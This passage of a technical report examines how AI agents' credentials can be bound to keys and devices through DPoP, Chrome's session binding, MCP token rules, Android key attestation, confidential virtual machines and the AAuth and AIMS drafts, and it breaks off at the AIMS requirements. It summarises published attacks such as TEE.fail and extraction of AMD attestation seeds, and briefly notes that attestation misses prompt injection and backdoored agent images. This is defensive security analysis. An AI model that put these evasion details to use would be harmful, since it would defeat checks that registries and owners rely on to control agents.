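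A matching proof, also shortened, has a header and a body:

```
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "jwk": { "x": "l8tFrhx-...", "y": "9VE4jf_O..." }
}
{
  "jti": "e1j3V_bK...",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "resource.example.org/protectedresource",
  "iat": 1562262618,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2..."
}
```

Here `jwk` is the public key, `htm` is the request method (GET means a read), `htu` is the request address, and `iat` is the time of signing. `jti` uniquely identifies the proof, and `ath` is a hash of the token.

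The service verifies the signature with the public key in the proof. Anyone can generate a key pair and sign with it, so the service also requires that H(public key) = `jkt` and H(token) = `ath`, where H is the SHA-256 hash function. The first condition holds only for the key that the client used when it obtained the token. The second prevents an attacker from using a proof made for one token with another. The service must also check that the method and address match the request and that the proof is recent, preferably no more than seconds or minutes old. The example token is valid for almost another hour when the client signs this proof, but the client needs a new proof for each further request.

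Mutual TLS (RFC 8705) instead ties the token to a certificate, which the client presents when it opens the encrypted connection. This protects the whole exchange, whereas a DPoP proof covers only the request's method and address. Fett and colleagues designed DPoP for programs that cannot easily use mutual TLS, such as browser applications, where client certificates are awkward for users. According to WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), the social network Bluesky requires DPoP, and FAPI 2.0, a security profile for high-risk services such as banking, accepts either DPoP or mutual TLS.

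### What a thief needs

If a key-bound token leaks through a log, a thief can't use it at services that check the binding, but a service that supports only bearer tokens would probably ignore the fingerprint and accept the token. Fett and colleagues accept this because it lets services upgrade at different times. But a service that supports both kinds of token must reject a key-bound token sent as a bearer token.

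If a log also contains a proof, the thief could reuse it for requests with the same method and address until it is too old. A service can prevent this by remembering each `jti` value and refusing repeats, although this is difficult when several servers share an address but not their records. The proof also doesn't cover the content of the request. If the registry used one address for all uploads, a quick thief could send different files with the agent's proof. The approvals that Ganesan and Schrock propose don't have this weakness, because the person signs a hash of the action.

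DPoP does not require the key to be kept in hardware, and the proof has no required field showing where the key is stored. A thief who copies both the token and a software key can therefore sign valid proofs on his own computer. His access lasts until the token expires, or longer if he also copies the refresh token, a secret that the client exchanges for new access tokens. In some cases DPoP binds the refresh token to the same key, but this does not stop a thief who has copied that key. The Nx script collected private keys that developers use to log in to servers, so attackers would probably collect DPoP keys too if those keys became common.

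With a device-bound key, an attacker has to sign on the agent's machine but can send the requests from another computer. Malware can get proofs signed on the machine and forward them to the attacker's computer for as long as the machine is online.

Malware may also be able to sign proofs dated in the future for use elsewhere, because the client writes the time into each proof. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and uses them elsewhere, avoiding the bank's audit controls. Each proof for using a token contains that token's hash, so the stored proofs become useless when the token expires. A server can make them useless sooner by requiring every proof to include a nonce, an unpredictable value that the server recently issued. Nonces are optional, so a registry has to turn them on if it needs to confirm that the key is still in use.

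An attacker whose code runs inside the client can also get around the binding. In a web application, he may be able to start a new authorization without any action from the user and have the resulting token bound to his own key. He can then use that token even when the victim's machine is off. To prevent this, the authorization server would need to control which keys it accepts.

### How Chrome binds a session

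DPoP protects tokens that programs send, but a person's logged-in session usually depends on a cookie. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, describe malware such as LummaC2 that copies cookies from an infected computer and sends them to the attacker, who can then get into the accounts without a password. They conclude that software alone cannot reliably prevent this theft on any operating system, because sophisticated malware can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies.

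With DBSC, malware can still copy the cookie, but the copy expires quickly. W3C, the main standards body for the web, specifies the process in a working draft, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025). When someone logs in, the site asks their browser to register a key and sends a challenge to sign. The browser generates a new key pair, stores the private key as securely as the device allows, and returns the signed challenge with the public key. The site records the public key and gives the browser a short-lived cookie.

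The browser sends this cookie with each request as usual. When the cookie expires, the browser holds back the next request, signs a challenge with the private key and sends the signed challenge to the site's refresh address. If the signature is valid for the recorded public key, the site issues a new cookie and the browser sends the request it held back. The browser may also renew the cookie before it expires to avoid this delay.

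A site needs two new endpoints, one for registration and one for renewal, but the rest of it can keep using cookies. The Trusted Platform Module, which can be slow, also doesn't have to sign every request. But the cookie is still a bearer token between renewals.

### How long a stolen cookie works

The draft lets the site choose the cookie's lifetime. For illustration, the table assumes that a DBSC cookie lasts ten minutes and an ordinary one lasts 30 days. It also assumes that in both cases malware copies the cookie once and then stops.

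| Time | Ordinary cookie | DBSC cookie |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00: the owner logs in | Valid for 30 days | Valid until 09:10 |
| 09:04: malware sends a copy to the thief | The thief can use the account | The thief can use the account |
| 09:10: the DBSC cookie expires | The copy still works | The copy stops working, and the thief can't sign for a new one |
| 09:11: the owner opens another page | Nothing changes | Her browser signs and gets a cookie valid until 09:21 |
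| 30 days after login | The copy stops working | The copy has been useless for almost 30 days |

The thief can use the DBSC cookie for six minutes. A cookie with lifetime *L* stolen at age *a* works for another *L* − *a*, so if thefts happen at random moments, the thief gets half the lifetime on average, which is five minutes here. An automated attack can do damage in that time, for example by creating an access token that outlasts the session. A site could prevent this by requiring a fresh login before such changes. It could also shorten the cookie's lifetime, but that would require more frequent signing.

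If the malware stays on the machine, it can copy each new cookie, and W3C expects that any program running as the user can probably get signatures from the key. If the owner removes the malware at 11:00, the thief loses access by 11:10, provided the site requires a fresh challenge for every renewal. Until then, DBSC mainly forces the malware to keep running on her computer, where security software has a better chance of finding it.

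If malware controls the browser when a user logs in, it can bypass the protection by registering a key that the attacker holds. Companies face a variant of this problem when staff reach many sites through one identity provider. The provider often doesn't ask for a password again, so malware can start a new session at one of those sites with its own key. To prevent this, the draft lets the site require the same key as the provider's session, a key the browser presumably created before the infection.

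Sites can also weaken the protection by keeping a long-lived cookie and accepting it without a signature. According to Google's developer guide, *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Chrome falls back to that cookie when it cannot use the short-lived one, for example because the user blocks third-party cookies. A thief who copies the long-lived cookie can then use it for more than ten minutes.

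### Why sites receive no attestation

The signed proof in DBSC contains its destination address, the challenge, the time and the public key, plus a session identifier when the browser renews a cookie. It has no attestation field. Rubery (2025), in *Intent to Experiment*, confirmed on a Chrome developers' mailing list that the design does not support TPM attestation for sites.

The signature proves to a site only that the browser still has the key. W3C's draft claims that the site can also know "with cryptographic certainty" that the key is protected against copying to another device, if the device was uncompromised at registration. That claim is too strong, because the site cannot inspect the device. The draft also lets browsers choose how to protect the key, and the options include operating-system storage, process isolation and secure hardware. Chrome on Windows uses a device-bound key,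 but the site never receives the evidence that would make it an attested key.

Google left attestation out of DBSC to protect privacy. Ackerman and colleagues write that the site receives only a public key for each session, with no device identifiers or attestation data, so that DBSC can't be used to fingerprint devices or track people between sites. According to Google's notes on the first trial, Chrome also deletes the keys when users clear a site's data.

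A participant in the mailing-list discussion also worried that sites might shut out people whose devices lack approved hardware. Rubery thought this unlikely while many Windows machines have no TPM, but he shared the concern about what could happen as more platforms support the feature. The privacy argument for websites matters less when a registry is deciding whether to let an agent publish, because the agent's owner may want the registry to recognise the machine.

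### Support and results in 2026

Chrome supports DBSC on Windows, where it keeps the keys in the TPM. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, gives Chrome 145 as the first version, while the April post by Ackerman and colleagues gives Chrome 146. According to the April post, Google planned to add macOS support in an upcoming release. Google is also considering software keys for devices without secure hardware, which would protect more devices but make it harder for a site to tell whether a key is held in hardware or software.

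Google is the largest known adopter. On 28 May 2026 it made DBSC generally available for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows, according to its announcement, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). The protection is on by default for Workspace, Google's office software for organisations, and administrators cannot turn it off. It also covers personal accounts.

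Adoption elsewhere was at an early stage. Okta, which sells login services, took part in trials. Report URI, a service that monitors websites' security, was testing DBSC on a small percentage of its logins in August 2026 and noted that no browser other than Chrome had shipped it. Microsoft helped design the standard and ran a trial in its Edge browser that ended in October 2025. Chrome's release notice, *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026), recorded no position from the makers of Firefox or Safari.

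W3C's architecture reviewers also objected to the design, mainly because the browser rather than the site starts each renewal. One of them, Jeffrey Yasskin, predicted that this would make DBSC easier for current partners to adopt but harder to adapt to later needs. Google's engineers replied that sites built from many separate applications could not practically manage the renewals themselves.

Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions, without giving a figure or explaining how Google measured it. A reduction is plausible given how DBSC works, but without numbers readers cannot tell how much theft it prevented and how much moved to unprotected sessions or to malware that acts on the victim's own computer.

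Unlike a passkey, a DBSC key signs without a person's touch, which makes it easier for agents to use. W3C's draft does not build on WebAuthn, partly for this reason. But DBSC protects only browser cookies, so it does nothing for a coding agent that uses an access token from the command line. If an agent works in its owner's browser, DBSC would protect its session from theft. If the owner instead copied her cookies to a cloud computer for an agent to use there, the copied session would fail at the first renewal, as a stolen one would.

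### What MCP requires

Agents that reach tools through MCP depend on the protocol's token rules, currently set out in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). That document is part of the 28 July 2026 revision, which WorkOS still described as current in September. The rules apply to many agents. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits.

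Authorization is optional in MCP. When a server reached over the web uses it, the agent's software must send an OAuth access token in a header that begins with "Bearer". DPoP requires a header that begins with "DPoP", along with the proof, and the July rules do not provide for either. An agent and a server could agree to use DPoP as an extension, but software that follows the rules as written will send bearer tokens.

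The revision does restrict where a token works. The agent's software must name the server it wants the token for, and each server must reject tokens issued for any other server. So a malicious server can't use a token it has received at another server that makes this check. But a thief who copies the token can still use it from any machine at the server it was meant for. Model Context Protocol (2026) also lists a new rule that binds a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them. This prevents the client from reusing them with another authorization server, but it doesn't tie them to a key.

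The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires secure token storage and recommends short-lived access tokens to protect against theft. If an agent's client software has no login credentials of its own, which is normal for a program on a user's computer, the authorization server must also replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. These measures shorten the time a stolen token works, but a thief can still use it during that time.

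WorkOS wrote in April that MCP recommends key-bound tokens. MCP's July rules don't mention DPoP or mutual TLS, but they require developers to follow the security practices of OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth, so any recommendation to bind tokens would have to come from that draft. A registry that wants key-bound tokens from agents can't assume that MCP software will supply them.

These rules don't apply to MCP servers that run on the user's machine and exchange text directly with the agent's software. Under the specification, these servers are supposed to take credentials from the environment, and Ganesan notes that malware on the machine can read credentials there.

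## Attestation in phones and cloud servers

Websites that use DBSC receive no evidence of where Chrome keeps a key. Android phones can supply such evidence for individual keys, and some cloud servers can supply evidence of the software they have loaded. In the package example, the registry could use evidence from the release approver's phone to check her key, and evidence from a cloud server to check the agent running on it.

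*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), which describes the IETF's Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) architecture, names the parties to such a check. The attester is the device, which produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence against a policy and issues an attestation result, which the relying party uses to decide what to allow. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce reliable evidence. One organisation can fill several roles, so a registry that checks evidence on its own server is both verifier and relying party.

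RATS does not specify a data format. The IETF later defined one, the Entity Attestation Token (RFC 9711), for claims about a device. Android and the processor maker AMD use their own formats.

### An approver's key on an Android phone

Suppose the registry has an Android app for approving releases and will accept only keys held in a phone's secure hardware. Enrolling a key would go roughly like this:

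1. The registry's server sends the app a fresh challenge.
2. The app asks the phone for a new signing key that needs a fingerprint for each use, and passes on the challenge.
3. The secure hardware generates the key pair and keeps the private key. It puts the public key in a certificate, together with the challenge and a description of the key and the phone, and signs the certificate with a separate attestation key.
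4. The app sends the server this certificate and the chain of certificates above it, which leads up to a root certificate from Google.
5. The server verifies each signature in the chain, compares the root with Google's published root keys and looks up every certificate in Google's revocation list.
6. The server compares the challenge with the one it sent, then checks the description against its policy.

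The phone is the attester and Google is the endorser. The server has to check the phone's evidence because a compromised phone could approve its own false evidence, according to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*.

The registry must compare the chain's root with Google's root keys because phones that launched with a version of Android older than 7 can produce certificates of the same form. Those phones sign them with a key that is in Android's public source code, so anyone can forge one. If the chain ends in Google's root and Google has revoked nothing in it, the key is in hardware Google believes to be secure and the description is accurate.

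An attacker with a genuine attested key could use it to sign one more certificate, for a key stored in a file, and include a false description of that key. Every signature in the chain would be valid, so a server that checked only the signatures would be misled. Android Developers therefore tells servers to trust only the description nearest the root, because the secure hardware did not issue any later ones.

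### The fields in the certificate

For the approver's phone, the description might contain the following values. The example is simplified and the values are invented.

```
attestationChallenge:      8d21f0...
attestationSecurityLevel:  StrongBox
hardwareEnforced:
  origin:                  GENERATED
  userAuthType:            fingerprint
  osPatchLevel:            202609
  rootOfTrust:
    deviceLocked:          true
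    verifiedBootState:     Verified
softwareEnforced:
  attestationApplicationId: the registry's app
```

The security level shows where the key is stored. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* defines three values. `Software` means the key is only as safe as Android itself. `TrustedEnvironment` means the key is in an environment isolated from Android, which is highly resistant to remote attacks and moderately resistant to hardware attacks. `StrongBox` means the key is in a secure element, which is similar to the hardware modules companies use to guard keys and is highly resistant to both kinds of attack. The `origin` field shows whether the hardware generated the key or an app imported it. An imported key may have copies elsewhere, so the registry should refuse it even if it is now stored securely.

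Android's security levels identify the kind of storage that holds a key, whereas the OpenID wallet specification rates how much effort an attack would take. Google's Android Developers guide *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* nevertheless fits Android's certificates into that specification by replacing the `key_storage` rating with the Android security level. An issuer can set a minimum level and specify how the user must unlock the key. If it sets neither, the defaults are `TrustedEnvironment` and no user authentication.

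A key marked `noAuthRequired` can sign without user authentication, which suits an agent but not an approver. For an approver's key, the registry should check for `userAuthType` and for `authTimeout`, a period during which one fingerprint can authorize several signatures. The stricter `trustedConfirmationReq` option makes the key sign only data that the user has confirmed on the phone. This requirement is close to the step-up approvals that Ganesan and Schrock propose.

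Such a field describes a rule for later signatures and does not show that anyone has agreed to anything. The phone can attest a key without asking for a fingerprint, even if signing with that key requires one.

The secure hardware enforces the rules under `hardwareEnforced`, so malware that takes over Android cannot turn off the fingerprint requirement. Android supplies the values under `softwareEnforced`, including the name of the app that may use the key. The registry can rely on those values only if Android is intact, so it needs the boot state.

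`Verified` means the phone checked its software at start-up against a key the manufacturer built in. `SelfSigned` means it made the same checks against a key the user installed. `Unverified` means the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, is unlocked, so the owner or an attacker may have changed anything. `Failed` means the software did not pass the checks, in which case the other boot fields are not guaranteed to be correct.

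The attestation certificate describes the phone when it generated the key. If malware arrives a month later, the old certificate won't show it. The registry can request a new attestation with a new challenge, and developer documentation from A-SIT Plus recommends doing so to enforce app updates. Even a new certificate wouldn't show malware that doesn't change the boot process or the patch level.

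### An agent in a confidential virtual machine

A coding agent is more likely to run on a rented server than on a phone. Cloud companies use a program called a hypervisor to run many customers' virtual machines on one computer. The hypervisor can normally read all of a virtual machine's memory, including any keys the agent holds. A confidential virtual machine prevents this by encrypting its memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives.

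Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how AMD's version works. Intel's equivalent is TDX, and the two differ mostly in names and firmware details. A small separate processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, measures the software as it loads. It goes through the initial memory one page (a small block) at a time and computes

*d*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*d*ᵢ, H(contents of page *i*), address, type, permissions)

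where H is the SHA-384 hash function and *d*ᵢ is the running result. Each step includes the result of the one before, so changing a single byte or loading two pages in a different order gives a different final value. That value is the measurement.

Suppose the registry will give a publishing credential only to an agent program that it has reviewed:

1. The registry sends the virtual machine a nonce.
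2. Software inside the machine generates a key pair and asks the Secure Processor for a report. With the request it supplies a hash of the nonce and the public key together.
3. The Secure Processor puts this hash in the report with the measurement and the firmware versions. It signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the chip during manufacture.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates to AMD's root, which it should already have on file.
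5. It checks that the measurement is the expected one, that the hash matches, that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off.
6. If everything matches, the registry encrypts the credential with the machine's public key and sends it.

The hypervisor relays these messages but cannot read the credential, because the private key is inside the encrypted memory. If the cloud company had started a modified agent, the measurement would differ and the registry would send nothing. Birkholz and colleagues describe the same arrangement for machine-learning models; the owner releases a model, or the key to decrypt it, only after a successful attestation.

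The registry also needs a trustworthy list of expected measurements, which RATS calls reference values. Somebody has to review each version of the agent's image, build it and publish its reference value, which changes with every security update to a measured component. Maintaining this list is probably the most laborious task for a registry meant to accept many different agents.

The registry could leave the checking to a separate verifier. In the RATS background-check model, the agent gives its report to the registry, which forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the agent sends the report directly to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to each service it uses. The registry then has to recognise only one kind of result, whichever processor the agent runs on. But a result can go out of date, so it needs an expiry time.

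AMD's measurement typically covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the small initial file system and the initial processor state. It leaves out anything the machine loads later from disk or downloads from the network, which may well include the agent's main program and its model. RATS addresses this with layered attestation, where each layer of software measures the next one before starting it. The registry must then check a longer set of measurements.

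Confidential computing hides the agent's private key from the cloud company, but unlike a phone's secure hardware, it may allow programs inside the virtual machine to read the key and send it out. The key is therefore no better protected than a software key against an attacker who can run code in the machine. If the registry releases a bearer token, confidential computing protects the token's delivery but not how the agent uses it afterwards.

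### What the evidence proves

| Question for the registry | Android key attestation | Confidential virtual machine report |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the key come from? | The secure hardware generated it, or an app imported it | Software in the measured machine supplied the public key |
| Where is the private key? | In the storage the certificate names | Not shown; it depends on what the software does |
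| Which code did the machine load? | Boot state and patch level of Android | The initial image, but nothing loaded later |
| Are the agent's instructions honest? | Not shown | Not shown |
| Did a person agree to the action? | Not shown, though the key may require a person for each signature | Not shown |
| Is the software free of flaws? | Not shown | Not shown |

Asad and colleagues say the measurement shows "identity, not behavior", and Hawkins notes the same limit. If someone builds a backdoor into an image, the Secure Processor still signs a valid report, so the registry is protected only if whoever reviewed the image found the backdoor.

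Prompt injection leaves the measurement unchanged. Measurement could still help indirectly if the reviewed image included a component that blocks publishing outside a mandate. The registry could then verify that this component was present at launch, but not that it is free of bugs.

Neither kind of evidence identifies the owner, so the registry also has to link the attested key to an account and an agent at enrolment. Birkholz and colleagues give the similar example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

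### Leaked Android attestation keys

Someone who obtains a phone's attestation key can sign a certificate that describes a key stored in a text file as a StrongBox key. The signature checks would all succeed, so the server's only defence is to check the revocation list.

Such keys do leak, and Google finds them through analysis of attestation data in use, social media and other public sites, and researchers' reports. It typically revokes them within several days, but may wait longer if it can first give the affected phones new keys or if the revocation would affect many devices. Until Google revokes a leaked key, a forger can use it to enrol software keys as hardware keys. A server that never checks the revocation list will keep accepting those software keys even after the revocation.

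The attestation certificates of phones that launched before 2021 have expired, but Android Developers recommends accepting them unless they are on the revocation list. If expired certificates were rejected, the owners of those phones could no longer prove where their keys are stored.

Google is replacing keys installed in the factory with Remote Key Provisioning. Under this system, which Android 12 introduced, a phone already in use receives short-lived attestation certificates from a server. Phones that launch with Android 16 can use only this method. For Android 15, Google's Android Open Source Project site describes the system as mandatory, but its Android Developers site describes it as optional.

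The new certificates can include an approximate count of how many certificates the phone has received in the past 30 days. A count far above average may indicate abuse. Google can also revoke a single device without affecting others. Remote provisioning prevents keys from leaking from the factory, but an attacker who breaks into a phone's secure hardware might still get that phone's key, though they would have less time to use it. Android Developers' claim that remote provisioning "prevents key leakage" is therefore too strong.

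According to the software company Comviva, Google activated a new root certificate for remote provisioning on 1 February 2026 and required phones that use the system to switch by 10 April. A server that still trusts only the old root will reject genuine phones that have switched.

### Physical attacks on confidential computing

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on Intel's and AMD's confidential computing. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device between the processor and its memory. The device uses cheap, off-the-shelf parts.

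The researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025) say they extracted secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, even with AMD's newer "ciphertext hiding" turned on. Some were attestation keys from fully updated machines that counted as trustworthy. With such keys, the researchers could also defeat attestation on Nvidia GPUs and run unprotected AI workloads that appeared protected.

TEE.fail was the first such attack to work on servers with DDR5 memory. Battering RAM and WireTap, published a few weeks earlier, worked on the older DDR4. SC Media attributes TEE.fail to deterministic memory encryption, which gives the same result whenever the processor encrypts the same data at the same memory location. An observer can learn about the data from these repetitions without breaking the cipher.

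The researchers also forged an Intel report with meaningless measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. A verifier could therefore follow every step correctly and still release a secret to software running outside a protected machine.

Both companies replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. According to the forum post, Intel assigned no vulnerability number and cannot repair its memory encryption through a processor update. AMD did not plan a firmware update.

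Whether this position is reasonable depends on who owns the server. Asad and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP users already trust the cloud company not to tamper with its hardware, even though they distrust the company's hypervisor. A large provider has guards, audits and a reputation to lose, so an agent in its data centre is fairly safe from TEE.fail.

The registry is in a weaker position than the agent's owner because it needs evidence about agents that belong to strangers. An attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and forge reports for software running anywhere, without getting into anyone else's data centre. AMD's or Intel's signature shows only that the key came from a genuine processor.

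To address this problem, Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a verifier trust only particular devices, such as those on premises it considers secure, rather than everything a manufacturer endorses. A registry could accept reports only from the servers of a few known cloud providers, but that would shut out even honest developers who run agents on their own hardware.

### A software attack in 2026

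Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe an attack on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, that needs no physical access. They assume the attacker controls the host computer and can replace the firmware stored on its motherboard, for instance through the server's remote management system. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from a dishonest cloud operator, who would have this access.

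Shen and Qin extracted the root seed, the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys. AMD had designed the derivation so that old firmware with known flaws could not pass itself off as new. In simplified form, the chip starts with *s*₂₅₅ = root seed and computes

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ)

as many times as needed. Firmware of version *v* gets only *s*ᵥ. Hashing works in one direction, so an attacker who steals *s*₃ from old firmware can compute *s*₂ but not *s*₄, and therefore can't sign as version 4. Someone who has the root seed can compute every value in the chain and forge a report for any firmware version, including ones that AMD has not yet released.

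The attack combined a firmware flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021 with missing write protection on the chip's storage for permanent settings. Shen and Qin reported the first part to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD acknowledged it, asked them not to publish until 12 May and issued a security brief. They reported the second part on 8 April.

Asad and colleagues write that AMD has patched the initial flaw. But an attacker who has already copied a seed can still use it to forge reports that list patched firmware, so a registry that requires the newest version would not be safe. AMD signs each processor family's certificates with a separate intermediate key, so the registry could refuse all Milan chips and still accept later ones. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan.

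AMD has responded to other attacks by adding fields to the attestation report. Its firmware now checks at start-up for memory that can be reached at more than one address, a weakness that the earlier BadRAM attack exploited, and the report shows whether the check finished. Version 5 of the report also lists which protections were active at launch and which are active now. These fields help a verifier assess a server if the report is genuine, but anyone who has the signing key can forge them.

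### Linking a device across services

The more narrowly a verifier limits which devices it trusts, the more it has to know about each one. An ordinary SEV-SNP report and the certificate for its signing key both contain a number unique to the chip. If an agent shows such reports to a registry, a shop and a bank, the three can compare numbers and tell that they are dealing with the same server. If the agent has that server to itself, this may effectively identify its owner.

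The rest of the report can also help attackers. Birkholz and colleagues warn that evidence describes the device's internal state in detail, and that an attacker who learns its firmware is outdated knows which weaknesses to target.

AMD offers cloud providers a different signing key, the VLEK, whose certificates leave out the chip's number. A verifier can still tell that the report came from genuine AMD hardware with a given firmware version, but not which chip produced it. A registry meant to accept only particular machines would have to require reports signed with a key that identifies the chip.

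Android limits linking. Remote provisioning gives each app its own attestation certificates, so two services with separate apps cannot match a phone by its certificate. The provisioning server presumably still can, since it counts the certificates it issues to each device. System apps can also request a device identifier, but Android computes it from the app's identity and a counter that changes every 30 days.

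A phone can also attest permanent identifiers, such as its serial number or IMEI, the number that identifies it to mobile networks. Companies use this to check that they have the right phones when setting up staff devices remotely. The app must supply the identifier, and the secure hardware only confirms that it matches, so an app can't use attestation to discover an identifier. A phone can also permanently destroy its stored copy of these identifiers, and it can then no longer attest them.

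In the passport model, services receive less information because the verifier receives the full evidence and can leave identifying details out of the result. The agent's owner then has to trust the verifier not to keep or share those details. Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) goes further by letting a device prove that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. A 2024 IETF draft, listed in Potaroo's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, fits this method into the RATS roles by adding a DAA Issuer.

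## Enrolling an agent's key under the AAuth and AIMS drafts

A registry that accepts strangers' agents would struggle to check evidence from every kind of phone, laptop and server. In two IETF drafts, AAuth and AIMS, a party closer to the agent checks the evidence and issues a credential that other services can verify. AAuth is a new protocol by Dick Hardt of Hellō. AIMS (Agent Identity Management System) is a model that combines existing standards.

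The AAuth and AIMS drafts differ on what agents lack. Hardt (2026) argues in *AAuth Protocol* that OAuth gives an agent no identity of its own, because each authorization server issues its own client identifiers and GitHub does not recognize one from Google. SPIFFE does identify programs, but he considers it useful only within a single enterprise, not for a developer's tool that runs outside one. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who define AIMS in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, see a greater danger in isolated projects reinventing existing mechanisms. According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the AIMS draft arose, the field has an "assembly gap", not a shortage of standards.

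Hardt's objection matters for a public registry because most agents that publish there belong to outsiders. AIMS supports access between organisations by chaining their OAuth authorization servers, but those servers presumably have to be set up to trust one another first.

### From a key to an agent token

*AAuth Bootstrap Guidance* (Hardt, 2026) describes how an agent gets its credential from an agent provider, typically the company behind the agent. AAuth allows a provider to use any enrolment procedure that produces a valid token. The document is informational, whereas the April version, *AAuth Bootstrap* (Hardt, 2026), was intended for the standards track.

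For an agent that runs as a phone app, enrolment goes roughly like this:

1. The user signs in to the agent provider through the app.
2. The app generates a key pair in the phone's secure hardware. Hardt calls this the durable key because it lasts as long as the installation.
3. The provider chooses a nonce, and the app obtains an attestation from Apple's App Attest or Google's Play Integrity service.
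4. The app sends the provider the public key and the attestation. The provider checks the attestation and records it with the user's account and a fingerprint of the key.
5. When the agent needs a token, the app generates another key pair in ordinary memory, the ephemeral key. The durable key signs a statement naming the new public key, and the ephemeral key signs the request.
6. The provider checks both signatures, applies its own policy and returns an agent token that contains the ephemeral public key.

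Hardt's example token, shortened, contains:

```
{
  "iss": "ap.example",
  "sub": "aauth:k7q3p9n2@ap.example",
  "ps": "ps.example",
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "crv": "Ed25519", "x": "..." } },
  "iat": 1746316800,
  "exp": 1746320400
}
```

Here `iss` is the provider and `sub` is the agent's identifier, which stays the same when the ephemeral key changes. `ps` names the person server, a service that represents the user and handles consent. The agent signs every request to the registry with the ephemeral key, so a leaked token is useless without that key, as with DPoP. The registry can verify the token with keys the provider publishes, even on the agent's first request.

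The example token lasts an hour, which Hardt gives as the typical value. He suggests 5 to 15 minutes for higher-stakes uses, and the protocol allows at most 24 hours. At each renewal, the provider can recheck the state of the device and the account. It normally does not require a new attestation, because the durable key's signature shows that the request comes from the same hardware, but it can require one on a schedule, such as every 30 days.

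With two keys, the slow hardware signs only renewals, and a leaked ephemeral key is useful only until the token expires. But the key that signs requests to the registry is a software key, even if the provider has attested the durable key. Malware that copies the ephemeral key and the token can publish from another computer for the rest of the hour. Malware that gets a single signature from the durable key might use it to renew with an ephemeral key the attacker generated elsewhere, which would give the attacker a new token with its full lifetime. A provider can avoid both problems by using the durable key for every signature, but each request then requires a call to the hardware.

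A public key and a valid signature don't show the registry which arrangement the provider chose, and the token has no standard field for key storage or attestation. Hardt lets providers add their own claims, for example to separate free accounts from business accounts with attested keys. A registry would have to be set up to interpret each provider's claims and would have to trust the provider that they are true, much as a service trusts an identity provider that sends the code `hwk`.

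### Evidence from phones, browsers, desktops and servers

Hardt's rule of thumb is that providers of consumer agents can do without attestation, while providers in finance, healthcare and company login usually need it. The choice also depends on what the agent runs on.

| Agent runs as | Where the long-lived key is | Evidence available at enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone app | Secure Enclave | App Attest: the key is in the Secure Enclave, and the request comes from the provider's app on a genuine device |
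| Android app | StrongBox, or the Android Keystore if the phone has none | Play Integrity: Google's verdict on the device, app and account |
| Web app in a browser | Browser storage, as a software key that scripts cannot export | The user's login, plus a passkey if the provider asks for one |
| Program on a managed desktop | Secure Enclave or TPM, in future AAuth guidance | Unspecified in AAuth; company device-management software in discussions of AIMS |
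| Self-hosted agent | Secure hardware where the machine has it | Control of a domain that publishes the public key |
| Cloud workload | Unspecified in AAuth; the platform decides in AIMS | Platform records, software measurements or confidential-computing reports |

According to Hardt, App Attest provides evidence about the key itself, while Play Integrity provides evidence about the device, the app and the account. An Android provider that wants proof of where the key is stored would also need the key attestation certificates described in the previous section.

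In a browser, a malicious script can request signatures but cannot read the key. Any protection against other programs on the computer depends on the browser, since no hardware holds the key. Requiring a passkey at enrolment shows that a person took part and gives the provider a stronger credential for later sensitive steps, but it does not move the agent's own key into hardware. Hardt also warns that passkeys can fail in embedded browser windows or when the user switches Chrome profiles, so a provider needs a fallback, which an attacker could try to trigger.

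A self-hosted agent is its own provider. The same private key signs its tokens and requests, and the user publishes the matching public key on a domain she controls. Hardt writes that the private key "should be hardware-bound where the platform supports it", but nobody checks whether it is. The registry can confirm only that the agent's key belongs to that domain, which is enough to recognise the same agent next time. Since anyone can register a domain, this link is not evidence that the agent is trustworthy or that its key is safe.

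Hardt has marked the desktop section "TBD" and has not yet covered cloud workloads. For end users' machines, minutes of a June working-group meeting (IETF, 2026) mention device-management software, which companies use to configure and monitor staff computers. For the cloud, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS to platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform signs a grant for the agent, and the authorization server that protects a service checks the grant against the platform's published keys. The service therefore relies on the platform to identify the calling agent.

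### What AIMS requires

The IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with the identities of running programs, adopted the AIMS draft in 2026. Kasselman and colleagues had published the draft as draft-klrc-aiagent-auth, and it is now called draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The wording below comes from version 03 of July 2026, the last under the old name, and the group may change that wording.

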